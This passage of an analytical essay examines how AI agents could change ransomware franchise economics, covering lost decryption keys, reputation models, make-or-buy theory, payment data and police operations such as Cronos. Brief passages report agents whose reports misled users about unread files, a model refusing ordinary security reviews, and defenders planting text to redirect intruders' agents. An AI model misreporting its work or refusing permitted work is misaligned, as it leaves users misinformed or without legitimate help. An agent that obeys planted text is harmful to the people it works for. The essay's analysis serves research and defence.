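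These are faults in malware rather than mistakes by agents during an attack. An operator that used copies of one agent for every attack would face the same risk at more stages, from choosing which data to copy to recording which key belongs to which victim. Human affiliates, by contrast, work in different ways and may notice that something is wrong.

### Planted text and exposed records

Agents act on what they read, and the owner of a network controls much of what an intruder finds there. A defender could plant text that sends an agent to worthless files or makes it reveal that it is a program. The agent in the JADEPUFFER attack reacted to planted text. Human intruders can fall for decoys too, but they are less likely to mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction from the person they work for. Nobody has published figures on how often this works against criminals' agents, so the weakness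 is plausible but unproven.

Agents' records are a clearer danger to the people who run the agents. The logs that let an operator check its agents also contain its targets, instructions and results in order. An affiliate who turns informer can describe the attacks he took part in, but a court may doubt his word. Police who seize the logs of operator-run agents could get a detailed account of every attack the operator has carried out. Researchers have already learned a lot from the files that an Aurora affiliate and the card thief left on their servers.

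The operator could delete its logs, but it would then struggle to find out why an attack failed. It might also lose information it needs to restore a victim's files.

### The model supplier as a new partner

An operator that replaces its affiliates with a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, depends on a company that doesn't want it as a customer. The supplier receives the agent's instructions and any stolen files the agent reads. It can refuse a request, change the model without warning or close the account, as Anthropic did with the extortionist it identified in 2025.

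Refusals can be hard to predict, even when the work is lawful. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three reviews that involved security or risk, although each was an ordinary request to look for problems in a company's own software. An operator would have to expect refusals even halfway through an attack.

Losing a supplier can also do more damage than losing an affiliate. LockBit had 194 affiliates, and most of them could leave without much effect on its income. But if all of an operator's agents run on one company's model, that company can stop them all with a single decision. The operator can't persuade the company to stay by offering it a bigger share of the ransoms, or take a complaint to a criminal forum.

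Some criminals buy illegally resold access to commercial models, which partly hides them from the supplier. But they then have to trust an anonymous human partner again. The reseller may take the money and disappear, sell the same account to several people, or keep copies of what passes through it.

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers escapes the supplier's control. But it has to pay for powerful machines and keep them running, and police may find and seize them.

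Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company rather than running them themselves. Smyth and colleagues rented all four of the open-weight models they tested. A hosting company can monitor and cut off its customers much as the original supplier could, so a downloadable model makes an operator independent only if the operator also hosts it. Changing the model doesn't cure false reporting either. When the open-weight agents left files unread, their reports misled the user in 65% to 85% of cases, compared with 59% to 96% for the closed models.

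### If agents lose the keys

Agent errors could also make victims less willing to pay groups that don't use agents. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) pointed out that victims will pay more for decryption when they are more likely to get their files back, so criminals normally benefit from returning them.

Human-run groups have mostly given keys to victims who paid. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) studied 481 attacks between 2019 and 2023, using records from police and a company that helps victims respond. Of the victims who paid, 2.5% never received a key, and 6.7% received one that was late, incomplete or did not work at first. Agents would do worse than people on the first measure only if more than one in forty paying victims never received a key. JADEPUFFER's agent lost the key in its first known attack, but one case is weak evidence of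 how often agents lose keys.

Suppose agents do lose keys often. How much this hurts careful groups depends on whether victims can tell them apart from careless ones. Cartwright and Cartwright (2019), in *Ransomware and Reputation*, model a victim who pays only if the ransom is less than the value of the files multiplied by the chance of recovering them:

*r* < *v* × *β*

Here *r* is the ransom, *v* is what the files are worth to the victim, and *β* is the victim's estimate of the chance of recovery. Suppose the values victims place on their files are spread evenly between $0 and $1 million, and the attacker can't tell who values them most. The attacker then earns most by demanding *β* × $500,000. Half the victims pay, so the average income per attack is *β* × $250,000.

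Suppose some groups always restore the files and others always lose the keys, but victims cannot tell them apart.

| Share of attacks in which the keys are lost | Chance of recovery | Best ransom demand | Average income per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| One in ten | 90% | $450,000 | $225,000 |
| One in four | 75% | $375,000 | $187,500 |
| One in two | 50% | $250,000 | $125,000 |

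If a quarter of attacks end in lost keys, a careful group loses a quarter of its income even if it makes no mistakes. Careless groups earn as much per attack, or slightly more, since they spend nothing on helping victims decrypt their files, so careful groups have no financial reason to stay careful. Cartwright and Cartwright show that if a criminal's own conduct doesn't affect what victims believe, and returning files costs anything, the best strategy is never to return them. Victims would eventually learn this and stop paying anyone.

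However, victims can often tell groups apart. If one failure would stop all future victims from paying a particular group, even a very impatient criminal has an incentive to return the files. In one of Cartwright and Cartwright's examples, this holds if he values income from the next attack at more than about 2% of the same income today. A brand therefore protects a careful group from other groups' mistakes, but it doesn't help a group whose own agent has lost the key, because the group then can't return the files even if it has an incentive to.

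Shared faults are especially bad for a brand. In another version of the model, victims judge a group by what happened to the last few victims who paid. If a group's agents lose one key in twenty at random, its record over its last ten payments will usually show no failures or one. But if a faulty update destroys the keys of ten paying victims in a row, its record shows no successes. Nobody pays after that, so the group can never improve its record. Real victims are less well informed, and a real group could start again under a new name, but it would also lose the good reputation it had built.

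News of failures does spread. In early July, Cawley (2026) wrote on the technology site TechRadar, in *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'*, that the JADEPUFFER attack was notable for losing the data it had encrypted. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser publicly advised Sicarii's victims not to pay because "you won't get anything useful back". *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), a more recent model in which payment also depends on reputation, suggests that authorities or insurers could keep reliable records of which attackers keep their promises.

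Victims can also ask for proof before paying, usually by having the attacker unlock a few sample files, but a successful test doesn't show that the other files can be recovered. VECT's malware leaves files below 128 kilobytes fully recoverable, so a victim who tested only small documents would get them back and could still lose every database. A victim who pays after such a test may distrust the next group's test, even if that group is honest.

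The fall in payments so far probably has little to do with agents. Coveware reports that a record low share of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, and that only 15% paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. It attributes this to growing doubts about what happens after payment, particularly with newer groups that focus on data theft. But in Sophos's annual *State of Ransomware* survey (2026), 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average of the past four years. The 15% and 48% figures cover different victims, but together they suggest that people still trust a decryption key more than a promise to delete data.

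Payment rates also seem to vary between groups. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) found that victims of the Akira franchise paid more often than average. Akira's demands were generally lower, so price rather than trust may explain the difference.

If lost keys made victims doubt that paying would recover their files, groups might rely more on data theft, which needs no decryption key. But victims would then be paying for a promise to delete the stolen data, which is the promise they already trust least.

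## Would operators gain, or would they lose their place?

Operators would gain from AI agents if they own something that affiliates can't easily replace, such as a name that victims trust. An operator that mainly rents out software would probably lose, because agents make it easier for affiliates to write their own. In 2026, the operators known to have AI tools have mostly offered them to affiliates rather than using them to replace affiliates.

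### Why hire outsiders at all?

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, when a business could in theory buy every task from an independent contractor. He argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that finding contractors, agreeing terms and checking that they deliver adds to the cost of buying. Managing employees costs money too, so a business does a job itself only when that is cheaper. Economists call this choice "make or buy".

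Oliver Williamson, who won a Nobel prize for this work, argued that the main risk in buying from outsiders arises when one partner has put in work that is worth little outside the deal, because the other can then demand better terms. An affiliate who has encrypted a victim's files with the operator's malware faces this risk because he needs the operator's key. Williamson's theory suggests that partners who can exploit each other this easily should belong to one firm, where a boss can settle disputes.

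Most ransomware operators hire outsiders despite the risk of being cheated, probably because attackers on a wage, like Conti's, are so hard to manage.

Agents make it cheaper for the operator to do the work itself, because the operator can log everything the agents do and doesn't pay them between attacks. *The Changing Economics of Cybercrime-as-a-Service* (Singh, 2026) describes more capable criminals using AI to bring selected jobs in-house, partly because having fewer outside partners reduces their exposure, while less capable criminals keep buying services. Singh, who works for the security company WithSecure, gives no figures for how many have switched.

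Coase also noted that most inventions make it cheaper both to manage work within a firm and to buy it from outside, so they can make firms larger or smaller. An operator could use agents to replace its affiliates, but it could also use them to vet recruits and check what affiliates report, which would make the franchise work better.

### How good would the agents have to be?

In the earlier example, affiliates persuaded 20% of victims to pay a $500,000 ransom, and competition for affiliates left the operator with $20,000 per attempt. Suppose the operator now runs agents instead, at a cost of $5,000 per attempt. Most of that would pay for people to supervise them, since the computing can be very cheap. The operator keeps the whole ransom, so if *p* is the chance that the victim pays, it does at least as well as before when

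*p* × $500,000 − $5,000 ≥ $20,000, which means *p* ≥ 5%.

The agents could therefore succeed a quarter as often as the affiliates without costing the operator anything.

| Result of 100 attempts | Affiliates | Operator-run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who pay | 20 | 5 |
| Ransoms collected | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Affiliates' share | $8 million | None |
| Agents and supervision | None | $500,000 |
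| Left for the operator | $2 million | $2 million |

The result depends much more on the ransom than on the cost of the agents. If supervision cost twice as much, the agents would need to succeed 6% of the time. If victims paid only half as much because they had heard that agents lose decryption keys, the agents would need to succeed 10% of the time.

These figures assume that each attack by agents replaces an attack by an affiliate. An operator with plenty of potential victims could use both, and an extra attempt at the full ransom would cover its cost if the agents succeeded 1% of the time. The operator might then be tempted to keep the best victims for itself. The Gentlemen's administrator already chooses targets for his affiliates and seems to carry out attacks of his own, so this conflict of interest doesn't depend on AI.

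Affiliates also take on risks that the operator would otherwise face. At a 5% success rate, an operator that spends $100,000 on 20 attempts has a 36% chance of earning nothing. In a franchise, the affiliates pay for most failures. They also commit the break-ins, leave traces on victims' networks and take the blame when an attack hits a hospital. An operator might accept a lower income to keep that protection, so a cautious one would probably want a success rate above 5% before giving it up.

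### What if affiliates have the same agents?

Suppose a skilled affiliate uses the same agents. He still succeeds 20% of the time, but his cost per attempt falls from $40,000 to $5,000. Suppose also that if he left the franchise, victims would not recognise his name and he could collect only half the ransom.

| Affiliate's average income per attempt, after costs | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
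| Stays in the franchise and keeps 80% | $40,000 | $75,000 |
| Works alone and collects half the ransom | $10,000 | $45,000 |

With agents, the affiliate would earn more alone than he used to in the franchise, so he could much more easily leave an operator that treats him badly. The operator still gets $20,000 per attempt, because its commission comes out of the ransom and the affiliate keeps everything he saves on costs.

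The affiliate may also become more valuable to the operator by attacking more victims. If he goes from five attempts a year to 50, the operator's commission from him rises from $100,000 to $1 million, so the operator has far more to lose if he leaves.

Even so, leaving would still cost him $30,000 per attempt, exactly as it did before. Agents reduce his costs by the same amount whether he stays or goes, so what matters is how much he can collect without the operator. If he could collect *R* in the franchise and *r* alone, with the same chance of success, he is better off staying as long as his share is at least

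*s* = *r* / *R*.

If an affiliate can collect $250,000 alone instead of $500,000 with the operator, the operator could in principle keep him with a 50% share. It would have to offer 80% if he could collect $400,000 alone, and 90% if he could collect $450,000. Cheaper break-ins would not by themselves force the operator to lower its commission. But if agents also wrote reliable malware, found the most damaging files and negotiated with victims, he could collect nearly as much alone as with the operator, which would have little left to sell him.

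Rival programmes could push the commission down sooner. Washinmura's *Check Point Research Publishes Findings Based on Leaked Internal Data* (2026) reports that The Gentlemen's administrator used AI-assisted coding to build the programme's entire management panel in three days. It is hard to charge much for a panel that can be built so quickly. The founder was himself a disgruntled affiliate, and AI now makes it easier for other disgruntled affiliates to start their own programmes.

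### What would still be scarce?

Starting a ransomware brand is easy, but keeping it going is hard. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) classifies groups by how long and how consistently they have operated. Of 139 groups that entered at its "Emerging" level, only about one in three will reach "Established", and those that do almost always show signs of progress within six months. An affiliate who goes independent is therefore more likely to fail than to build a name that victims recognise.

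However, a brand protects an operator less than this suggests. A new group, The Gentlemen, listed 35 victims in its first quarter, 182 in its second and 277 in its third. GuidePoint Security had never seen a group become established so fast. An experienced founder and generous terms for affiliates apparently made up for its lack of a track record.

Negotiation also takes judgement, although operators may not be the only ones who have it. Check Point Research describes a case from The Gentlemen's leaked records in which the group asked for $250,000 and settled for $190,000. A language model can write the messages in such an exchange, but it is less clear whether it could judge when to settle, or whether an operator would trust it to. If agents learn to negotiate well, both operators and affiliates will have them.

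AI agents can't give criminals a place to live where they are safe from arrest. Russian-speaking operators probably rely on local authorities to leave them alone, which would explain why LockBit took its ban on Russian victims so seriously. Criminals elsewhere have less protection. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Spanish and German authorities dismantled the KillSec operation and that Dutch authorities arrested a suspect linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters. But this protection depends on where a criminal lives, so an affiliate in Russia may have it without belonging to a franchise.

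Laundering is similar. The people who convert ransoms into ordinary money need contacts and have to be trusted with the cash, and a better language model doesn't provide either. But some affiliates already launder their own shares, so not all of them need an operator for this.

### Was access ever the constraint?

In their RUSI commentary, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl think the debate about AI and ransomware starts in the wrong place. So many organisations have poor security that the supply of victims is effectively unlimited. If criminals already have more victims than they can handle, a tool that breaks into more organisations doesn't relieve a shortage. They compare most cybercriminals to badly run start-ups, which stick with whatever works until it stops paying. Their evidence includes leaked chats from the Black Basta group, whose members used ChatGPT for chores such as fixing code and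 checking stolen email addresses.

TeamPCP, which steals passwords and other secrets from software suppliers, fits this argument well because its difficulty was turning access into money. According to GuidePoint Security, the group had far-reaching access but made money from it through partnerships with ransomware affiliates, rather than encrypting anything itself.

Cl0p's attack through the file-transfer program MOVEit is RUSI's main example. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) compares it with other campaigns in which Cl0p used one software flaw to steal data from many organisations at once. Multiplying Coveware's estimates gives a rough number of victims that paid in each campaign.

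| Program exploited | Organisations affected | Estimated share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | At least 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None seen | None seen |

MOVEit gave Cl0p roughly twenty times as many victims as GoAnywhere, but only two or three times as many payers. These estimates come from cases Coveware handled, so they may be wrong for the whole campaign. Even so, lack of access clearly did not limit Cl0p's income.

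RUSI and Coveware disagree about what limited Cl0p's earnings. RUSI points to signs that Cl0p struggled with the workload. Coveware puts more weight on the victims, many of whom could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken and saw little point in paying. Agents that could read the stolen files and talk to thousands of victims at once might have made Cl0p far richer if RUSI is right, but if Coveware is right, they would mostly have sent more demands that went unpaid.

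Cl0p's later campaigns favour Coveware's explanation. In 2025 the group stole data through Oracle's business software. Coveware found that few victims even replied, although the data was often sensitive and they usually couldn't tell what was missing, which should have made them more willing to pay. In its latest campaign, which exploited the Windchill engineering software, Cl0p had named about 71 victims by late September 2026, and GuidePoint had not confirmed any payments.

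RUSI's argument is weaker for small organisations. Criminals could always have broken into them, but many were not worth a skilled person's time, and agents relieve that shortage of time. In the invented example, a human attack that costs $40,000 and succeeds 20% of the time needs a ransom of at least $200,000 to break even. If agents cut the cost to $5,000 without lowering the success rate, a ransom of $25,000 is enough.

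GuidePoint now makes a similar argument. In July it described AI mainly as a productivity tool for work that criminals already did. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that by October the firm was telling insurers to revise any model that treats attacker effort as a limit, and that it expected more losses at organisations once too small or obscure to be worth attacking. GuidePoint's report cites a campaign in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents against print-management servers and compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds of launch. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, but these figures don't measure how many of them would pay a ransom.

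### Have profits fallen far enough?

A criminal who needs malware, access and stolen data now buys them from different people and puts the pieces together. Hilt and McArdle, of the security company Trend Micro, expect a central program to do this instead by directing a team of specialised agents. They call the change a move from "Cybercrime-as-a-Service" to "Cybercrime-as-a-Sidekick". In the long run, they think criminal leaders would design and train AI systems rather than carry out attacks themselves.

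Hilt and McArdle agree with RUSI that adoption depends on how well existing methods pay. RUSI doubts that criminals will adopt agents widely unless those methods become much less profitable. Hilt and McArdle expect adoption to surge when the methods pay less, provided the new technology is good enough. But they believe that ransomware has already reached this point, while RUSI still calls it profitable.

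Recent payment figures fit Hilt and McArdle's view better. GuidePoint handled 29 ransomware negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18 in the same quarter of 2025.

| GuidePoint's cases | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 18 | 29 |
| Share of clients who paid | 50% | Just under 21% |
| Average payment | $240,000 | $321,000 |
| Approximate total paid | $2.2 million | $1.9 million |
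| Average income per negotiation | $120,000 | $66,000 |

The last two rows follow from the others. Attackers were involved in 61% more cases and collected slightly less money, so their income per case fell by about 45%. A drop like that should make criminals look for cheaper labour. But only about six clients paid in the 2026 quarter, and GuidePoint says that its cases are more severe than average, so a few large payments could have changed these figures.

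Coveware's larger set of cases shows the same general trend. Its overall payment rate was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, then a record low, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. The rate reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026. It rose slightly in the third quarter, but within its normal variation between quarters, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Chainalysis estimates that total payments also fell by about 25% between 2023 and 2025.

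Total income is a poor guide to profit, however, because nobody knows what the attacks cost. A group that uses agents could take in less per case and still make more profit. Cheaper attacks let criminals tolerate more refusals, but if victims refuse because they don't believe the criminals' promises, lower costs don't change that.

Criminals could also respond without changing how they divide the work. Coveware expects some groups to return to encryption, since victims who need their files back are more likely to pay. That would help operators keep their place, because affiliates would again need the operators' malware and decryption keys.

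### Reading what they have already stolen

RUSI expects AI's first important effect to come after the theft, when it helps crews find valuable information in the files they have copied. Crews could then use that information against the victim or make money from it later.

FulcrumSec, the group that used a language model to find leverage in stolen files, is the best-documented example. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the model went through a very large collection of stolen data and identified people who appeared in more than one database, which is tedious for a person but easy for software. Researchers at Trend Micro reached a similar conclusion with a demonstration system. Hilt and McArdle report that it sorted large amounts of stolen data, which used to take people weeks, and picked out the most valuable targets.

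Old stolen data also has value. The Gentlemen used files stolen from a British software consultancy to attack a company in Turkey, then encouraged the Turkish company to take legal action against the consultancy. RUSI also points to Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace that opened in March 2026 to sell data from ransomware attacks. If it lasts, an operator with years of stolen files may have an archive that a new group couldn't quickly match. But affiliates often keep copies, so the operator may not be the only seller.

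There is little sign yet that better analysis persuades more victims to pay. Coveware's latest figures suggest that slightly more than 20% of victims of pure data theft paid in the third quarter, up from 15% in the second. RUSI's argument would predict a rise, but Coveware sees nothing unusual in this one. FulcrumSec's share of Coveware's cases reached 4%, which shows that the group was active but not that its victims paid.

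The kind of data stolen seems to matter more than how well criminals analyse it. Payments that GuidePoint linked to ShinyHunters averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026, while Cl0p's Windchill campaign led to no known payments. Cl0p took mostly engineering files, which create less legal pressure than customers' personal details. A language model can find damaging files faster, but it doesn't help if the stolen data contains none.

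Some of the most profitable thefts also depended on people. In the second quarter, Coveware attributed much of a sharp rise in the average payment to the Silent Ransom group, which stole sensitive records from law firms. Its members phoned employees and sometimes walked into offices pretending to be technical staff. Agents may eventually make convincing phone calls, but the office visits still require a person.

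### What operators are selling

Several groups have shared their best AI tools with their affiliates, which they would have little reason to do if they were about to replace them. Black Kite's *Ransomware Groups Are Vibe-Coding Their Way Past Old Defenses* (2026) reports that TITAN AI Team offers affiliates analysis of the stolen data, an assessment of the regulations a victim may have broken, and a calculation of how much to demand. An affiliate would previously have needed a skilled analyst for this.

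ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, describes an earlier example, a franchise called Global that promoted AI chatbots to affiliates in 2025, apparently to help them negotiate. ISACA treats this as competition for recruits, like Qilin's offer of legal advice. Global has since shut down, so the chatbots were not enough to keep it in business. Aurora's operator apparently shares AI tools as well, so operators seem to be doing more than advertising them.

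This looks like a decision to keep buying labour and to make the franchise worth joining. It also makes economic sense for an operator whose agents are useful but unreliable, because affiliates supervise the agents and bear the losses when they fail. As the agents improve, the operator could take back the work. By then it would have learned a lot from watching affiliates use the agents.

This evidence is biased toward groups that recruit affiliates, though, because they have to advertise. A group that runs its own agents has good reason to keep quiet, so investigators would find it mainly through mistakes or leaks. The advertisements show that the franchise model is adapting to AI, but not how many groups have already left it.

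### More brands, but not more loners

If agents let people attack without an operator, the number of independent attackers should rise. The number of brands, at least, has risen. Check Point counted 91 in the second quarter and 117 in the third, when leak sites listed a record 2,830 victims. The ten largest groups' share of listed victims fell from 71% in the first quarter to 49% in the third.

The ten largest brands still averaged about 139 victims each, compared with 13 for the other 107. Qilin and The Gentlemen together kept about a quarter of the total, so the leading franchises have not obviously suffered. Some of the small brands may barely exist. Orova listed 35 victims in August and two in September, and DeadLock published a batch of what seem to be old cases.

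AI is also only one possible reason for the growth. When a group closes, its affiliates often reappear under other names. According to ISACA, DragonForce's offer to let affiliates create their own brands has probably added to the growth. GuidePoint Security began tracking 25 new groups in the second quarter and judged only five to be defunct, but its figures don't separate groups that use agents from the rest.

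The share of Coveware's cases involving "Lone Wolf" attackers, who operate independently of any named group, is a more direct test. It fell from 17% in the second quarter of 2026 to 6% in the third. If agents were quickly freeing affiliates from their operators, it should have risen. A change over one quarter is weak evidence, and an independent attacker who invents a brand would add to the brand count instead. But the figures don't support the idea that franchises are already losing their place.

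Agents can't leave, which may give operators a stronger reason than cost to try them. GuidePoint Security found that ransomware groups usually shut down because affiliates left, members fell out with each other or the group abandoned its infrastructure, rather than because of direct police action. RansomHub, once among the most active groups, effectively stopped operating in mid-2025 after its administrators and affiliates apparently lost trust in each other. An operator who has watched that happen might accept worse results from agents to avoid the same risk.

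### How much more ransomware?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how AI affects the harm from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. It estimates these numbers without useful AI, with the best models of autumn 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks.

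Two of the nine cases were ransomware attacks by moderately capable criminals, one on small companies and one on large ones. With better AI, the estimates showed more criminals attacking small companies and many more successful attacks on them, but little change in the number of criminals attacking large companies. This fits GuidePoint's warning about small victims and makes it less likely that agents will quickly turn beginners into rivals of the largest groups.

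The number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause of a change in risk in any of the nine cases. The reasons given included a greater chance of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure. Both support RUSI's point that breaking in is only part of the business, and suggest that an operator with good infrastructure could benefit more from agents than a person working alone.

The estimates are too uncertain to show how large the effect would be. Nine human experts made estimates for the small-company case, and for the other cases the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. In the small-company case, which both assessed, the humans' predicted increases in risk were much larger than the model's, sometimes more than ten times as large. For large companies, the model's estimates showed AI slightly reducing the risk from ransomware, partly on the grounds that the tools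 would mislead their users. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The AI in the study is also out of date. Its best model solved 55% of the tasks in one of the benchmarks, while models from late 2026 can take over whole simulated networks that no model could fully take over a year earlier. The AI that real criminals use is therefore probably closer to the study's hypothetical model than to its 2025 one, at least in technical skill. For small companies, the human experts expected the most harm from the hypothetical model and disagreed most about how much harm it would do.

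## What have police actions against ransomware franchises achieved?

Police have badly damaged individual franchises, but groups now name more victims on their leak sites than ever. Ransom payments have fallen since 2023, probably in part because of police action. The best-known police operation, against LockBit in 2024, worked largely by making affiliates afraid to deal with the operator.

### How often do groups stop?

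In *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024), Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues used leak sites to measure what happens to a group after police act against it. They collected the names of 12,250 victims that 134 groups had posted between February 2020 and March 2024. They searched for public actions against those groups and found 29, which involved arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, free decryption tools, the takedown of a leak site, or some combination of these.

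Twelve of the 29 police actions came too late, because the group had already stopped naming victims or changed its name. After the other 17, the group carried on in eight cases, stopped in seven and changed its name in two. Cl0p and LockBit each appear twice among the eight because these are counts of actions, not groups.

| Action against an active group | Carried on | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|
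| Arrests only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen cryptocurrency only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Free decryption tool only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leak-site takedown only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown with arrests, a decryption tool or both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Taking down the leak site looks like the most effective method. The group stopped after five of the eight actions that included a takedown, but after only two of the other nine. These numbers are small, and some of the classifications are doubtful. Egregor is apparently counted twice, once for the arrest of its affiliates and again for a takedown six days later. DarkSide seems to count as stopped by a takedown, although it may have taken its own site offline. BlackCat counts as continuing after the FBI's December 2023 raid, but it closed within days of the end of the data.

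Some of the groups that stopped would probably have done so anyway. Meurs and colleagues tested their result against a baseline of zero, which assumes that no group stops without outside pressure, but they also cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. Police were also more likely to act against groups with many victims, and with many large companies among those victims, so the results may not hold for small groups.

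Leak sites are also an imperfect measure of crime, since they can miss victims who pay, and a group that names no new victims may still be attacking. Most importantly, a leak site belongs to a brand, so if a franchise closes and its affiliates join a rival, the brand counts as stopped even though the same people are still breaking into networks. When Meurs and colleagues report little displacement, they mean that few groups rebranded.

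They also compared the number of victims before and after a police action for groups that kept posting. The number fell in six of nine comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant and the periods varied greatly in length. For example, the data end two weeks after police took over LockBit's site. Cl0p's count rose from 131 victims before a seizure of its cryptocurrency to 399 afterwards.

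Of the thirteen police officers, prosecutors and security specialists who gave the researchers their views, six thought arrests had a significant effect, and four said it depended on whom police arrested. Nine thought that taking down a leak site was mainly symbolic, though one officer among them added that it annoys operators and damages their reputation. Lusthaus's work suggests that reputation does much to hold these partnerships together, so damaging it is more than symbolic.

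Meurs and colleagues advise police to take frequent, smaller actions and vary their methods so that groups cannot prepare. They did not compare frequent actions with rare ones, so this advice rests more on theory than on their data. But it fits what they found about speed. On average, takedowns came 197 days after a group named its first victim, arrests after 399 days and sanctions after 727. If police wait until they can name the culprits, the group will often be gone by then.

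### Operation Cronos

LockBit was the largest ransomware franchise in the world when police acted against it. Trend Micro attributes 25% to 33% of all ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit. Estimates of its total takings range from $120 million, reported at the time by Krebs on Security (2024), to more than $500 million, reported in SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026).

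On the evening of 19 February 2024, LockBit's websites went offline. An hour later they came back under the control of Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation with the FBI, Europol and forces from several other countries. Police seized nearly three dozen servers and arrested two alleged members. According to an agency statement quoted by Security Affairs, they also took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates and seized the system that affiliates used to copy victims' data.

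Police then used LockBit's leak site against it. They kept the design, including the countdown clocks LockBit had used to threaten victims, but when the clocks ran out, they published criminal charges, free decryption tools and screenshots of LockBit's internal panel. Each affiliate who logged in to the panel found a message addressed to him personally, saying that police had taken control and might contact him. Police also published a list of affiliates' usernames.

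This was deliberate. Europol's Jean-Philippe Lecouffe told reporters that the operation had severely damaged not only LockBit's capabilities "but also their credibility", according to Fortune (2024). One observer quoted by CyberScoop called it a psychological operation. A few days later, police announced that LockBit's spokesman, LockBitSupp, "has engaged with Law Enforcement", without explaining what this meant. Within an hour, Trend Micro saw people on Telegram calling him a snitch. The announcement took police almost no effort, and LockBitSupp had no good way to disprove it.

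In May 2024, the National Crime Agency named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Britain, the United States and Australia froze any assets he held in their countries and banned him from entering.

The agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February and that only 69 affiliates were still active, compared with the 194 it had identified before the operation. This comparison exaggerates the fall, because the 194 include everyone who had used the programme in the period police could see, and many of them had probably left before the operation.

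Trend Micro's evidence, which does not rely on police figures, supports the same conclusion. The company saw a clear drop in LockBit infections among its customers. LockBit posted 95 victims after the operation, but it had attacked more than two-thirds of them beforehand and had copied others from rival groups' sites. In one of the few new attacks, the ransom demand was only $2,800.

LockBitSupp's response made his programme less attractive. He searched affiliates' records for infiltrators, expelled affiliates who had never brought in a ransom, and demanded a deposit from newcomers. One access broker advertised entry to a network but refused to sell it to anyone from LockBit, either because the broker feared the police or because of the forum case over an unpaid broker.

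### LockBit's return

LockBit never stopped completely after Cronos, although SC Media said in its headline that the operation "dismantled" the group. Within four months, LockBit had claimed attacks on Croatia's largest hospital and on a Canadian pharmacy chain, which had to close all its stores for more than a week.

On 30 September 2024, police brought LockBit's seized leak site back online with a countdown, and the next day they used it to announce more arrests. Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes how one alleged LockBit developer was arrested at France's request while on holiday. Police also identified a man named Ryzhenkov as an affiliate who had built more than 60 attacks and tried to extort at least $100 million, according to SecurityWeek. American prosecutors charged him over earlier attacks that used different ransomware.

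Hackers damaged LockBit further in May 2025 by leaking its panel. Arete, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, thought the leak could make affiliates trust LockBit even less.

Even so, LockBit released a new version of its malware in September 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it and three other groups claimed 41% of all listed victims, according to a daily.dev summary of Check Point's figures. Americans, once more than half of LockBit's victims, were now about a fifth. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) reports that LockBit posted 26 victims in one week of June and 33 in the next, then slowed to four to ten a week from early August. A second tracker, RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, shows a similar pace, with 18 posts in the 30 days to 22 August.

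These are LockBit's own claims, and it has padded its list before. If they are accurate, ten victims a week would be less than 5% of what all groups listed in the third quarter. Cronos therefore seems to have turned the market leader into a weak competitor for about a year and a half. LockBit's recovery since then has been uneven. This is a substantial result for one operation, though it falls far short of closing the business.

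### Operation Endgame and the suppliers

Cronos targeted one franchise, while Operation Endgame, which Europol announced in May 2024, targeted suppliers used by many franchises. Endgame began with loaders, which are programs that install other malware on a computer, then expanded to money-laundering services and networks of infected computers. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* tracks the operation's effects up to September 2025.

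Police carried out the main rounds of takedowns in May 2024 and May 2025. In September 2024, American and European authorities also seized the systems of Cryptex and two related payment services, which the United States says laundered more than a billion dollars. As in Cronos, the seizures came with publicity. Police released videos aimed at particular criminals, partly to frighten them and partly to persuade them to give information.

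Franchises became more careful. Recorded Future saw established groups post fewer open advertisements for affiliates. Operators screened applicants more strictly, preferred Russian speakers, whom they thought less likely to be police or researchers, and sometimes demanded a deposit of around $5,000. Many operators banned affiliates after a month of inactivity, and one did so after ten days. These precautions make infiltration harder but also shrink the pool of people an operator can recruit.

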